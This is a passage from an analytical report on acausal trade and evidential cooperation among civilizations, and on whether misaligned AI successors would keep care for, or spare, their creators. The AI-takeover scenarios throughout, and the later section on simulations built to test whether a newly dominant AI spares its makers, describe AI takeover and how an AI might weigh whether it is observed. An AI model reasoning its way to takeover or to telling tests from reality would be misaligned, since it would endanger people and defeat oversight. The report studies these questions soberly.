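The first half of this objection has little bearing on p, because a species that ruins itself before building a powerful AI leaves no successor of either kind. Such disasters might even raise p, if the caution that gets a species past nuclear weapons also helps it with AI. The second half is stronger, since Soares was pessimistic about humanity's chances and humans are the only example we have. Another forum commenter reasoned similarly about acausal trade, arguing that if the risk from AI is very high on Earth and nothing suggests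 that Earth is unusual, unaligned AIs might make up most of the potential trading partners.

But pessimism about Earth doesn't make p small enough for a slight degree of care to matter. Someone who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of failure, and that other civilizations face similar odds, should put p at about 0.1. For pessimism alone to bring p down to a millionth, they would have to expect 999,999 failures in every million attempts.

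Finnveden falls between the two positions. He doubts that, in expectation, significantly more civilizations are under misaligned AIs than have evolved species' values. If he is right and all the civilizations' regions are the same size, p is about a half or more.

We can adjust for size. If a fraction n of successors are aligned, and each holds r times as much as a misaligned one, then

p = nr / (nr + 1 − n)

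If n is two-thirds and r is one-half, then p is one-half (this report's calculation). A reader of Soares's post suggested that the size of a civilization's region depends almost entirely on how early the civilization evolved, which has no obvious connection to whether it succeeds at alignment. Even spending an extra thousand years on alignment would barely shrink the region. The main reason r might differ from 1 is that some species may not want distant galaxies.

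Solving alignment may also not be enough to put a species' values in charge. Another reader worried that a civilization could solve alignment and distribute the technology widely, but then let everyone's short-sighted incentives lead it to disaster. For that reason, the reader roughly halved the odds of a good outcome. Halving p would halve E in the first two rows of the table, but care would still contribute almost none of E.

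### A total without a common cause

E adds together resources that serve very different ends. Suppose a million successors hold equally large regions. With the figures from the table's fourth row, one successor is aligned, and about 800,000 of the others care about their creators, but each gives them only a thousandth of what it holds.

Together, the creators direct 0.08% of the universe, far more than the aligned successor's 0.0001%. But no one group of creators directs more than a billionth, so the aligned successor directs a thousand times as much for its makers as any caring AI does for its own (own arithmetic). One group might use its billionth for music, another for raising as many young as possible, and a third for a religion that the first two would find repellent.

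Each caring AI could truthfully say that it cares about "the ones who made me", but those words refer to a different species for each AI. Similarly, nearly all parents care about their own children, but this doesn't give them a shared aim, as a wish to end child poverty would. If two children are competing for the same place at a school, their parents want opposite outcomes, even though each would say "I want my child to get in".

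Even if almost every AI keeps a little care for its creators, it doesn't follow that almost every AI holds the same value. An AI that wants to make crystals and cares only about its own creators is indifferent to whether an AI in another galaxy spares that AI's creators. If it found out that 800,000 other AIs had the same disposition, it would learn something about how AIs develop, but it would gain no new allies.

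### How much of E is good by human standards?

People care about this total only insofar as they value what the various species do with their resources. Finnveden guesses that the average overlap f between our values and those of other evolved civilizations is about 18%, excluding civilizations that care only about their own surroundings. If this overlap applies to everything in E, the part that is valuable by human standards is f·E. That is 1.8% of the universe's potential value when p is 0.1 and s is a millionth, and about 0.014% when p is a millionth and s is a thousandth (own arithmetic). In the first case, the AIs' care contributes only about 0.00001 percentage points.

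Soares would probably use a much lower f. He suspected, without confidence, that a future under a random alien species would be orders of magnitude worse than one under humans who never built superintelligence. If it were two orders of magnitude worse, f would be 1% or less, and both results would fall at least eighteenfold.

He also sorted possible futures into seven categories, judged by human values at their broadest, including a regard for strange minds. A "strong utopia" achieves at least 95% of the potential value. A "weak utopia" falls short of that but is at least as good as filling our part of the universe with glorious civilizations of ordinary humans. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling the same region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. The two "meh" categories are no worse than empty space, and differ in whether they contain much conscious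 experience. A "weak dystopia" is worse than empty space, and a "strong dystopia" is about as bad as physics allows.

| Outcome | Random alien species with aligned AI (Soares) | Misaligned AI built by humans (Soares) | Misaligned AI built by humans (a reader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1% | under 0.5% | – |
| Weak utopia | 1% | under 0.5% | – |
| Pretty good | 43% | under 0.5% | – |
| Conscious meh | 22% | 10% | 10% |
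| Unconscious meh | 27% | 90% | 60% |
| Weak dystopia | 5% | under 0.5% | 30% |
| Strong dystopia | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | – |

(Percentages for Soares calculated from his odds and rounded. The reader gave figures for three categories only.)

Soares's off-the-cuff estimates give an alien species with aligned AI nearly an even chance of a future that is at least pretty good, and a misaligned AI almost no chance. Evolved minds come from processes similar to those that produced humans, so he expects more of them than of misaligned AIs to want something that humans recognize. He also thinks that consciousness depends on accidents of evolution that AI training is unlikely to repeat. He was about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of random, independently produced superintelligences would be conscious.

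The reader gave a weak dystopia 30% because of how people train AIs. Developers often use targets that are meaningful to humans but aren't what humans really value, such as predicting what people will do. A powerful optimizer aimed at such a target might fill the universe with distorted versions of things we care about. Bensinger replied that this training is too coarse to produce anything so close to what we care about. Far more arrangements of matter related to predicting humans are unconscious than conscious, and an AI would build a whole conscious mind only if its goals were right in many details.

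This dispute concerns far more resources than care does. Suppose misaligned successors hold 90% of the universe, and three in ten of them make their regions worse than nothing, at −1% of the ideal. They would subtract 0.27% of the universe's potential value. That is about 20,000 times what care adds by human standards if the caring AIs give away a millionth of their resources and f is 18% (own arithmetic). If Soares and Bensinger are right, the harm is close to zero.

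The overlap may also differ between the two parts of E. If patient, well-coordinated species are better at alignment, hive minds may be overrepresented among the makers of aligned successors. The species that live on an AI's gift would be the ones that rushed or quarrelled, making them more like humans in this respect. Their values might therefore be closer to ours, though their aims could just as easily be quarrelsome.

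### One minor concern in many AIs

General kindness changes this result because it can give the AIs a shared concern. Suppose the 800,000 caring AIs in the example want weaker agents to get what they want, wherever those agents live and whether or not they built the AI. Each AI still devotes 99.9% of its resources to its own main goal, but these goals all differ, so each gets at most a millionth of the universe. The remaining 0.1% from every caring AI goes to the same concern for weaker agents, which gets 0.08% of the universe in total, or 800 times as much as any AI's main goal (own arithmetic).

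With N successors of equal size, nearly all of them misaligned, the shared concern receives about q·s and each main goal about 1/N. The shared concern is therefore the larger whenever

N > 1 / (q·s)

For q = 0.8 and s = 10⁻⁶, that takes 1.25 million successors. Cook's simulation has about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, so about 180 such volumes would contain that many (own arithmetic). If each AI gives away only 32 solar systems, the number of successors needed rises to about 4 × 10¹⁸.

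E hardly changes. Living species at the smelters' stage may be rare, so a kind AI would still spend most of its gift on its own creators, and the same species would receive nearly the same stars. Human values would also gain about as much, because we value a spared alien species equally, whatever the AI's motive. But the crystal-making AI would now want even an AI it can never meet to spare that AI's own creators, which gives the two something they could trade over.

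That requires the kindness to be universe-wide. An AI that helps only the weak agents within its reach has no stake in what its counterparts do elsewhere, even if they have the same kind of motive. The AIs must also mean roughly the same thing by kindness. If there were a hundred equally common versions, each would get 0.0008% of the universe, still eight times as much as any AI's main goal would get (own arithmetic). But some versions might oppose others. An AI that thinks it kind to upload every weaker species would work against one that thinks it kind to leave them alone.

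Aligned successors could have the same concern and devote more resources to it. Soares tentatively guessed that many alien species would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly. Suppose aligned successors hold a tenth of the universe, one in ten of them is friendly, and the friendly ones devote 1% of their resources to weaker agents. The friendly ones would then provide about 140 times as much as all the misaligned AIs that give away a millionth of their resources (own arithmetic, on invented numbers). Unless aligned successors are extremely rare, most of the kindness in the universe could come from them.

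## How should estimates of acausal trading partners change?

AIs that want weaker species to survive everywhere have a reason to trade with each other, but they would need a way to cooperate without exchanging messages.

### Twenty letters

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* explains ECL with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each get a letter asking them to reply with C or D, and they can't talk to each other. Replying C gives each of the other 19 $2. Replying D gives $5 to the person who replies. Everyone cares only about their own money, and the letter tells them that the organizer chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

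Whatever the others do, you are better off replying D. But if everybody reasons this way, each person gets $5, whereas each would get $38 if everybody replied C. Your reply doesn't affect the others, but it is evidence about what they will do, because they are working through the same problem in much the same way. If you reply C, you should expect more of them to do so too. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality. Evidential decision theory supports it, because under that theory you judge an action by what you should expect to happen given that you take it. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, usually doesn't.

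Cooperating can be worthwhile even if the others aren't copies of you. Let the correlation c be how much your replying C raises the probability that each other person replies C. Cooperating gains you 19 × $2 × c in expectation and costs you $5, so it is worthwhile if c is above about 13%. With a million players, the threshold falls to one in 400,000 (own arithmetic).

Oesterheld relies on such large numbers. He supposes that 99.99% of agents make choices that have no connection to ours. If the remaining 0.01% still includes a billion agents, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

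Distant agents can promote each other's values even though they can't send each other money. In Oesterheld's example, you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has hardly any left. You could reduce it a little further, for a gain of 1, or create a society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who want such things. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things, but with a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she reasons as you do, your decision to build the society is evidence that she will relieve the suffering.

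This differs somewhat from the trade in which a crystal-making AI reasons about one particular civilization. According to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a companion piece that answers common objections, an acausal trader usually wants to verify that the other agent is cooperating, while someone doing ECL doesn't. ECL may not even involve two agents who help each other. Oesterheld thinks we should help cooperators who can never help us, because our choice correlates with the choices of agents who can help us but whom we can't help. A "trading partner" in ECL is therefore anyone who reasons this way, whose choices correlate with ours, and whose values someone far away could promote.

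### Does a little care create new partners?

Oesterheld gives five conditions for taking part in acausal trade. An agent must care about the state of the world, not only its own actions or feelings, and about regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out roughly what it wants, it must be able to do something for them, and everyone must benefit.

An AI that wants crystals everywhere in the universe meets the conditions for acausal trade that concern what an agent cares about, even if it doesn't care about its creators. If it wants crystals only in its own region, it doesn't meet them, and caring about its creators won't change that, because they live in the same region, where distant agents can't do anything for them directly.

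These estimates could change if misaligned AIs care about species throughout the universe, because even a faint wish for those species to survive can dominate a decision. Suppose an AI that wants to make crystal values the survival of each species, wherever it lives, a millionth as much as all its crystal. If one of its choices is evidence that 10 million more species will survive, their survival counts ten times as much in that choice as all the crystal (own arithmetic, on invented numbers).

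This requires the AI to add up everything it wants in a single sum and to care as much about the ten-millionth species as about the first. If each of its values instead controls a separate share of its resources, it can trade on behalf of its kind values only with their small share. Finnveden discusses something like this second case when he addresses people whose values are only partly universe-wide. He treats ECL as advice about what to bargain for on behalf of that part of their values. Most humans interested in the subject are probably in this position, and an AI could be too. But he also points out that AIs might not have universe-wide values by default, or might not be willing to cooperate in this way.

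So learning that most misaligned successors had a little care would increase our count of partners only if that care were universe-wide. Even then, it would add only AIs whose main goals are local.

### Dividing the gains

In the game of letters, everybody wants the same thing and has the same two options. But civilizations will differ in their values, opportunities and resources, so they need a way to decide how much to do for whom.

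Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Suppose instead that two of them each give extra weight to their own values. Each can either gain x for itself or give the other slightly more than x, and each chooses to gain x. Both would have done better if both had given. As long as they maximize different things, they can find further exchanges like this that benefit both.

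The weights can't all be equal. If a millionaire and a beggar gave equal weight to each other's preferences, the millionaire would devote half of her money to the beggar and get very little back, so she would have no reason to take part. Oesterheld therefore suggests making each value system's gains proportional to the resources it brings. He also expects agents to benefit more from helping agents they correlate with more strongly. If two agents can each take a reward or give the other a larger one, giving is worthwhile only when the larger reward is at least 1/c times the smaller, where c measures how strongly their choices correlate. When each has an 80% chance of doing whatever the other does, c is 0.6, so the gift must be worth at least five-thirds of what the giver gives up.

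We can get a first estimate of how much a group matters as trading partners by multiplying its resources by its average correlation with us. Finnveden applies this rule to a case where all actors have equal power. Ten times as many share our view of suffering as share our view of a good future, but the first group correlates with us half as strongly as the second. This makes reducing suffering five times (10 × 0.5) as important as it would otherwise be.

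Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem. He proves that cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their values to reach an outcome where no one can gain without someone else losing. But putting everyone's values on a common scale and adding them up can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would have had without a deal, could be a better choice. Agents who can't communicate might converge on it because it stands out among the alternatives.

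Treutlein's model also helps us see when there is much to gain. Let p be the probability that a random other cooperator has different values from yours. You benefit from the compromise if

p × (what you gain when one of them cooperates) > (1 − p) × (what you lose when one of your own kind cooperates)

If you think 10% of cooperators have values different from yours, then for cooperation to be worthwhile, you must gain at least nine times as much when one of them cooperates as you lose when someone with your values does. In Treutlein's example with two value systems, returns diminish because utility grows with the square root of resources. If each side thinks that half of all cooperators have the other side's values, each devotes half of its resources to those values and gains 41% in utility. If each thinks that only 10% do, it devotes 1.2% of its resources to them and gains 0.6% (calculated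 here from his model). The gains shrink more slowly as this share falls if each doubling of resources adds the same utility.

His account leaves two problems unresolved. Nobody bargains in ECL, so it is unclear what "without a deal" means, and the answer affects how much each party gets. A subgroup may also do better by leaving the grand compromise and cooperating only among its own members. Both problems would be worse for creators who have only a small gift of resources, since they would bring little to any group.

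### How much more is a random civilization worth?

Some work on AI would benefit many civilizations' values, not mainly our own. Finnveden's examples are preventing a misaligned AI from being spiteful, being unwilling to compromise, or making rash early commitments that it can't undo. He asks how much more valuable such work is if ECL is right.

Consider N distant civilizations. For civilization i, v(i) is the overlap between its values and ours, and c(i) is the correlation between its choice and ours. The average of v(i) is f. We can either benefit our own values by x units or benefit the values of a random civilization by one unit.

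Without ECL, the first option is worth x and the second is worth f, so we should help the random civilization if x is below f.

With ECL, our choice is also evidence about the others' choices. If we benefit our own values, each civilization becomes more likely, by c(i), to benefit its own by x, which is worth x·v(i) to us. Added up, that option is worth

x · Σ c(i)v(i)

If we benefit a random civilization, each of the others becomes more likely, by c(i), to do the same. We value each such act at f, so the total is

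f · Σ c(i)

Our own single act is one term among so many that Finnveden leaves it out. The second option is now better whenever x is below f · Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i). ECL has multiplied the value of helping a random civilization by

M = Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i)

To estimate M, Finnveden splits the correlations in two. Let a be the average correlation weighted by how much each civilization's values overlap with ours, and let b be the average weighted by how much they don't. Then Σc(i)v(i) = N·f·a, and Σc(i) = N·(f·a + (1 − f)·b). Dividing the second by the first gives

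M = 1 + (b/a) · (1 − f)/f

The formula depends only on the ratio of b to a. If all our correlations were a thousand times weaker than we thought, M would stay the same, provided there were still enough civilizations for their choices to outweigh ours.

Finnveden estimates f at 18% by considering two kinds of values he might end up with. He puts a one-third chance on fairly simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise, he expects to have complex values and to care about a benefit to one of these civilizations 10% as much as about an equal benefit to his own. He then guesses that we correlate a third as strongly with civilizations that don't share our values as with those that do. This gives M ≈ 2.5, which raises the value of a benefit to a random civilization from 18% to about 45% of an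 equal benefit to our own values.

He calls these numbers terrible and asks readers not to take them too seriously. He suspects that with much more thought he would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

### Adding the AIs

Finnveden's 18% leaves out civilizations run by misaligned AIs because he initially assumes that our choices don't correlate with theirs. He later expects that including them would at most double the value of work that benefits distant civilizations, since he doubts that they greatly outnumber evolved civilizations and thinks we have less reason to cooperate with them.

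We can use his formula to see what residual care does. The rest of this calculation is the report's own arithmetic. Suppose there is one AI-run civilization for every evolved one, and the AIs' values overlap with ours only because each AI spends a share s on its creators, whose values overlap with ours by f on average. An AI's overlap is then s·f, and the average over all civilizations is

f′ = f(1 + s)/2

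If the AIs give their creators nothing, average overlap falls from 17.8% to 8.9%. Giving the creators a millionth raises it to 8.900009%, taking the 8.9% as exact, and giving them a tenth raises it to only 9.8%.

The result for ECL also depends on how strongly the AIs' choices correlate with ours. In the table, "worth" is the value to us of benefiting a random civilization, which may be run by AIs, relative to an equal benefit to our own values. To the precision shown, a share of one millionth gives the same figures as a share of zero.

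| Correlation with AIs | Multiplier M, s = 0 or 10⁻⁶ | Multiplier M, s = 0.1 | Worth, s = 0 or 10⁻⁶ | Worth, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54 | 2.54 | 0.226 | 0.249 |
| A tenth as strong as with evolved civilizations that have other values | 2.73 | 2.72 | 0.243 | 0.266 |
| As strong as with evolved civilizations that have other values | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.393 | 0.418 |

Helping a random civilization is worth less than the 45% in Finnveden's example because half of the beneficiaries now mostly want things like crystal. If the AIs' choices correlate with ours, we recover some of that loss, since our helping them is evidence that they will help us.

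Care slightly lowers the multiplier in the last two rows. An AI that devotes some resources to values like ours already does us a little good by pursuing its own goals, so there is less to gain from, in effect, persuading it to help others.

Several of these assumptions exaggerate the effect of care. The s in the formula should be the share of any additional resources that the AI gives its creators, which is almost nothing if its care saturates. Even if we valued the creators' projects as much as our own, a millionth share would raise average overlap by only half a millionth. Accidental overlap in the AIs' main goals could matter much more. If we valued crystal at 1% of our own projects, average overlap would rise by half a percentage point, more than 50,000 times the rise when caring AIs give away a millionth.

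But we might learn something about the correlation if care turns out to be common. Finnveden expects the correlation to be weaker with AIs than with evolved aliens because AIs' minds are less like ours and they face different decisions. If most misaligned AIs are kind to their creators because they absorbed attitudes from the creators' records, they might also have absorbed ways of reasoning from those records, including arguments about cooperation with distant agents. Moving from the second row of the table to the third raises the worth of helping a random civilization from 24% to 39%, whereas increasing the creators' share from a millionth to a tenth raises it by less than three percentage points. If the AIs are kind only because their makers rewarded them for being helpful, we learn much less about how they reason.

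### Should we count the surviving creators?

Creators who survive and govern themselves are also possible partners. Like us, they evolved, so their choices probably correlate with ours more strongly than their AI's choices do. If half of all successors are misaligned, and 80% of those give their creators some resources, the number of evolved species with something to trade is 80% higher than if no AI cared. If each of these AIs gives away a millionth of its resources, the combined resources of evolved species rise by less than one part in a million (own arithmetic).

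We can compare the creators with their own AI in the same way. The creators control s of the region's resources and correlate with us by some amount c_C. The AI controls 1 − s and correlates with us by c_A. The creators matter more to us as partners only if

c_A / c_C < s / (1 − s)

For small s, the creators therefore matter more than the AI only if its correlation is less than about s times theirs. If the creators have a millionth, the AI's correlation must be about a million times weaker than theirs. If they have 32 solar systems, it must be about three billion billion times weaker (own arithmetic).

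Even a small chance that c_A is above zero can make the AI a more important partner than its creators. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI's correlation is a tenth of the creators', and otherwise it is zero. In expectation, the AI still counts for a thousand times as much as creators with a millionth of the resources (own arithmetic). If c_A were known to be exactly zero, perhaps because an AI that has outgrown its makers doesn't reason like a human, the creators would be the only partners in the region, however few resources they had.

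A small budget matters less if a distant agent wants something that takes few resources. Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that values someone, somewhere, having proved the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) but places no value on further proofs. Creators with one star could supply that one proof, but almost anyone else could too.

The correlation c_C may also be lower than it looks. Our choices resemble those of a species that is about to build powerful AI and doesn't know whether it will keep control. Creators living on a gift from their AI face different choices, since they no longer decide how to build it. They may also have learned a lot about which values other civilizations hold.

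From our point of view, the creators' most important choices probably came before the takeover. Suppose they had a one in 1,000 chance then of making their AI cooperative enough to spend 1% of its resources on distant civilizations' values. In expectation, that directs ten times as many resources to those values as the creators would own if the AI gave them a millionth of its resources (own arithmetic, on invented numbers). This figure is the same whether or not the AI spares them. A civilization that died out could therefore have been a better trading partner than one that lives on in comfort.

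Creators who lost nearly everything would get more if weights were set by what agents would have agreed to before they knew their situations. Oesterheld describes two agents who will share the output of a cake machine. One prefers strawberry cake and the other vanilla. Each will have a button that sends cake to itself and another that sends 20% more to the other agent. While neither knows which flavour the machine makes, giving both equal weight seems fair to both. But if the machine makes vanilla, equal weights send all the cake to the vanilla lover. The strawberry lover will keep to the plan only if it acts on what it would have agreed to earlier. Oesterheld favours giving this kind of reasoning a role in decisions.

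Species that haven't yet built a powerful AI are in a similar position, since none of them knows who will lose control. If they could agree on the weights in advance and kept to them, species that kept control of their AIs would still give weight to the values of species whose AIs took everything. Surviving creators would then get much more weight than their resources suggest, and so would the values of extinct species. Residual care would add little to either, because at the time of the agreement it raises the resources each species expects to control by much less than a millionth.

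### Another way to count

Average overlap treats a civilization as sharing our values to some degree. We can also ask what fraction F of all AIs have our values outright. One model built to compare work on alignment with work on making AIs cooperative starts from this question. Let m be the fraction of civilizations that have our values, and let h be each civilization's chance of aligning its AI. The model also supposes that a misaligned AI built by a civilization with other values has ours by accident with probability F. Then

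F = m·h + (1 − m)(1 − h)·F

If m is 10% and h is 50%, F is 9.1%. AIs that other civilizations built by mistake account for 4.1 percentage points of this, or almost half (own arithmetic).

That is a generous assumption about mistakes, and its author allows that the true rate could be far lower or even zero. If it is zero, F falls to 5%. If every misaligned AI then gives its creators a millionth, species with our values get another 0.000005 percentage points. Accidents would provide more than care does as long as at least about one in nine million misaligned AIs end up with our values (own arithmetic). This agrees with the calculation from average overlap.

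The model also includes an effect that Finnveden's formula leaves out. If we decide to work on making AIs cooperative, that is evidence that similar civilizations will do the same and therefore spend less time on alignment. Each unit of evidence for one of three kinds of work is assumed to count as half a unit against each of the others. Including these modest correlations did not overwhelm the other considerations, but it changed the conclusion in many cases. An estimate that counts distant civilizations as partners in one project should therefore subtract what they would otherwise have done.

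### Is the correlation strong enough to act on?

All of these estimates assume that our choices are evidence about agents whose values differ from ours. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. In the model of decision-making he sketches, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, b/a in Finnveden's terms would be close to zero. We would then have many distant counterparts, but most would already want what we want, so there would be little to trade.

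Some sceptics reach a similar conclusion by considering where correlations come from. Animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and evolution has only occasionally produced the same design twice. If two agents make the same decision for the same reasons, the likeliest explanation may likewise be a shared origin, such as similar brains and experiences, which would also give them similar values. The sceptics suggest that a person's choice after lunch is better evidence of what she would have chosen before lunch than of what a random alien with the right decision theory would choose, and even her before-lunch self might decide differently because of her mood. If she does have counterparts with other values, she can't tell which values those are, so she might give up some of her own goals to help agents whose choices aren't correlated with hers.

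Oesterheld anticipated part of this objection. Decision theories are about how to achieve goals, whatever the goals are, so two agents can reason in the same way and want opposite things. He notes, for example, that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives priority to reducing suffering, both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values. Even a group of sadists playing the game of letters with hours of torture as the prize would have reason to cooperate. He also thinks that learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should make us expect slightly more cooperation from others, and certainly not less.

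His examples show that agents can reason alike and still have different values, but they don't show how often this happens, which is what b/a depends on. Yudkowsky and Tomasik are also humans of the same period who have read many of the same things, so they are weak evidence about aliens and weaker evidence about AIs.

Finnveden notes that the argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever one's values are, which suggests that values shouldn't affect the correlation much. But he also thinks that our choices may mainly be evidence of how people very similar to us react to such arguments, and that sharing our values may be part of being similar. He thinks his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He had humans in mind, so the figure for aliens could be lower.

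The next table shows how much depends on this ratio. It uses Finnveden's f of 18%, and an f of 1% for someone who shares Soares's low opinion of what alien species would do with the universe.

| b/a | M if f = 18% | Worth of helping a random civilization | M if f = 1% | Worth of helping a random civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 34 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 10.9 | 0.11 |
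| 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.01 |

(Own arithmetic from Finnveden's formula, for evolved civilizations only.)

If DiGiovanni is right and b/a is about 0.01, ECL adds only 5% to the value of helping distant civilizations for someone who already cares about them as much as Finnveden does. It doubles that value for someone who cares very little, but only to 2% of the value of an equal benefit to their own goals. That would rarely justify changing one's priorities.

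The objection weakens the case for trade with misaligned AIs more than the case for trade with evolved species, since AIs share neither our origin nor our values. Residual care does little to answer it. An AI that devotes a millionth of its concern to its creators has values almost entirely unlike ours, so if correlation depends on shared values, it should still correlate with us very weakly. The objection applies somewhat less to surviving creators, because they evolved, as we did. But only those with values close to ours would correlate strongly with us, and we have the least to gain from trading with them.

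The sceptics' argument that we know too little about what aliens want is weaker against help that many species would welcome. We can guess that an alien species would prefer more space to less, and cooperative AIs to aggressive ones, without knowing its values in detail. Work on making AIs less spiteful would benefit many value systems, including our own, and much of it is worthwhile even if ECL is wrong. Giving up something we value for a particular alien project is harder to justify.

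DiGiovanni later wrote that his argument basically holds up, though he no longer considers the subject that important compared with others. Finnveden also thinks that most decisions about ECL can wait, because future agents will know much more about which values exist and will directly decide what to do with whole galaxies. Many of those agents may be the AI successors. Their choices could correlate with each other much more strongly than with ours, since their minds may be more alike and they will face more similar decisions.

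## Would successors trade to protect each other's creators?

An AI that doesn't care enough to spare its creators might still do so if a distant agent made it worthwhile. Finnveden thinks evidential cooperation could have this effect, but only if somebody far away has universe-wide values that specifically favour preserving civilizations that haven't yet built powerful AI, and prefers this to other uses of the same resources. If the AI's distant partners all want music, cooperating with them gives it a reason to make music but doesn't make its creators any safer.

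Creator-specific care doesn't supply such a buyer, however common it is, because each AI cares about a different species. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives a similar example, in which many superintelligences each have the preference "I want high reward". Another superintelligence with that preference may do them little good, because it wants high reward only for itself.

General kindness can supply a buyer, provided that it is universe-wide.

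### A thousand kind AIs

Suppose that an AI gives up m = 10⁻⁹ of what it could otherwise achieve if it spares its creators, which is the top of Christiano's range. Suppose also that it values the survival of any creator species, anywhere, at g = 10⁻¹². If it considers only its own creators, it loses a thousand times as much as it gains by sparing them. Every AI that reasons this way kills its creators, even though each would prefer that the others spare theirs.

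Now let N of these AIs act on a joint policy of sparing their creators. Each still gives up m, but it gains N·g, because N species survive. The policy is worthwhile for all of them when

N > m/g = 1,000

With creator-specific care, an AI gains nothing from the other species' survival. It compares 10⁻¹² with 10⁻⁹ whatever N is, so the case for the policy collapses. (This and the other calculations in this subsection are the report's own arithmetic, on invented values of m and g.)

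The kind AIs are in the position of villagers who all want a clean river, when no household gains enough from its own restraint to stop polluting. Each AI would do best if the others kept to the policy and it didn't. It therefore needs to treat its own choice as evidence about the others' choices, as in Oesterheld's game of letters. If its sparing its creators makes each of the other AIs more likely to do the same by an amount c, it should spare them when

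g·(1 + c(N − 1)) > m

With c at 1%, this takes about 100,000 AIs, and with c at 0.01% it takes about 10 million.

| Situation | What the AI loses by sparing its creators | What it gains | Does it spare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General kindness, acting alone | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | No |
| General kindness, joint policy of 7,000 AIs | 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| Creator-specific care, joint policy of 7,000 AIs | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | No |
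| General kindness, 7,000 AIs, c = 1% | 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | No |
| General kindness, a million AIs, c = 1% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| General kindness, joint policy of 7,000 AIs that all want the same crystal everywhere | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | No |

The last row matters because Bostrom raises the possibility that almost all alignment failures, across civilizations, produce AIs that are misaligned in the same direction. If they all want the same crystal and care about it everywhere, each AI also counts the crystal that the others give up as a loss. The joint policy then multiplies the losses as much as the gains, so the trade-off is the same as for one AI acting alone. With these values of m and g, the policy can't benefit an AI on balance if more than one in 1,000 of the others share its main goal and care about it everywhere. The policy therefore needs AIs that share kindness but differ in almost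 everything else they value. Yet the more alike their minds are, the more strongly their choices correlate, and the more likely they are to want the same crystal.

The calculation also assumes that an AI values the thousandth surviving species as much as the first. If it only wants a hundred species to survive somewhere, it can never gain more than 10⁻¹⁰, which is too little. If it cares about the fraction of species that survive, each species matters less as N grows, so adding more AIs doesn't help.

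Agreement would be easier if sparing creators meant giving up less. If the only loss is a month's delay, m is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ and 18 AIs are enough. An AI with g = 10⁻¹² would spare a species like the smelters without any agreement, because their solar system is only a 5 × 10⁻²² share.

### Ten planets for one

Aligned successors could also trade for the protection of species whose AIs had taken over, if their makers wanted those species rescued. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that humanity do this if it succeeds at alignment and settles a large part of the universe.

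Humans and their AIs would run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be good enough that an AI just clever enough to take over could not tell them from reality. When an AI in one of them took control, the humans would watch what it did. To earn a reward, it would have to prevent rival AIs, otherwise leave its people unharmed, and change its own code so that it could never harm them. It would have to make this change before it became clever enough to tell whether it was in a simulation. An AI that did all this would receive ten planets in the real universe, and one that didn't could expect at most a computer to run on.

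A misaligned AI in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. By sparing its creators, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. An AI that wants as many planets' worth of crystal as possible should spare them if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above one in 11 (own arithmetic). It can still conquer the universe afterwards, and by the time it is sure that its world is real, it can no longer harm its creators.

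Despite the title of his post, Matolcsi says there is no trick. People in worlds where alignment succeeds give up resources to protect people in worlds where it fails, and the simulations are a convenient way to describe that trade. Some readers thought the simulations added nothing, because a sensible AI would consider how much crystal it could expect to gain, not how many copies of itself were in simulations. Matolcsi kept them because the first AI to take over might not reason so well.

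He also recognizes that a planet may be a small part of what the AI gives up. If rival civilizations are expanding towards it, he estimates that a year's delay could make it lose up to a hundred-millionth of its resources. He thinks humans could still offer more than that. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could together give up a hundred-millionth of it, though more would have to contribute if alignment succeeded in fewer than half of all worlds.

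### Could the winners pay?

Soares had argued against weaker versions of this idea two years earlier, and he debated the new one in the comments. He insisted that an AI would spare its creators only if someone offered it more crystal than it would get by killing them, not because it belonged to a friendly community of clever reasoners.

His main doubt was whether humans who succeeded would have enough to offer. He explained it using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. A 20% chance of success doesn't have to mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly certain and the 20% may only reflect our ignorance. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the successful branches would make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total.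 Even if humans in those branches spent everything they had, they could hardly buy one star for humans in the others.

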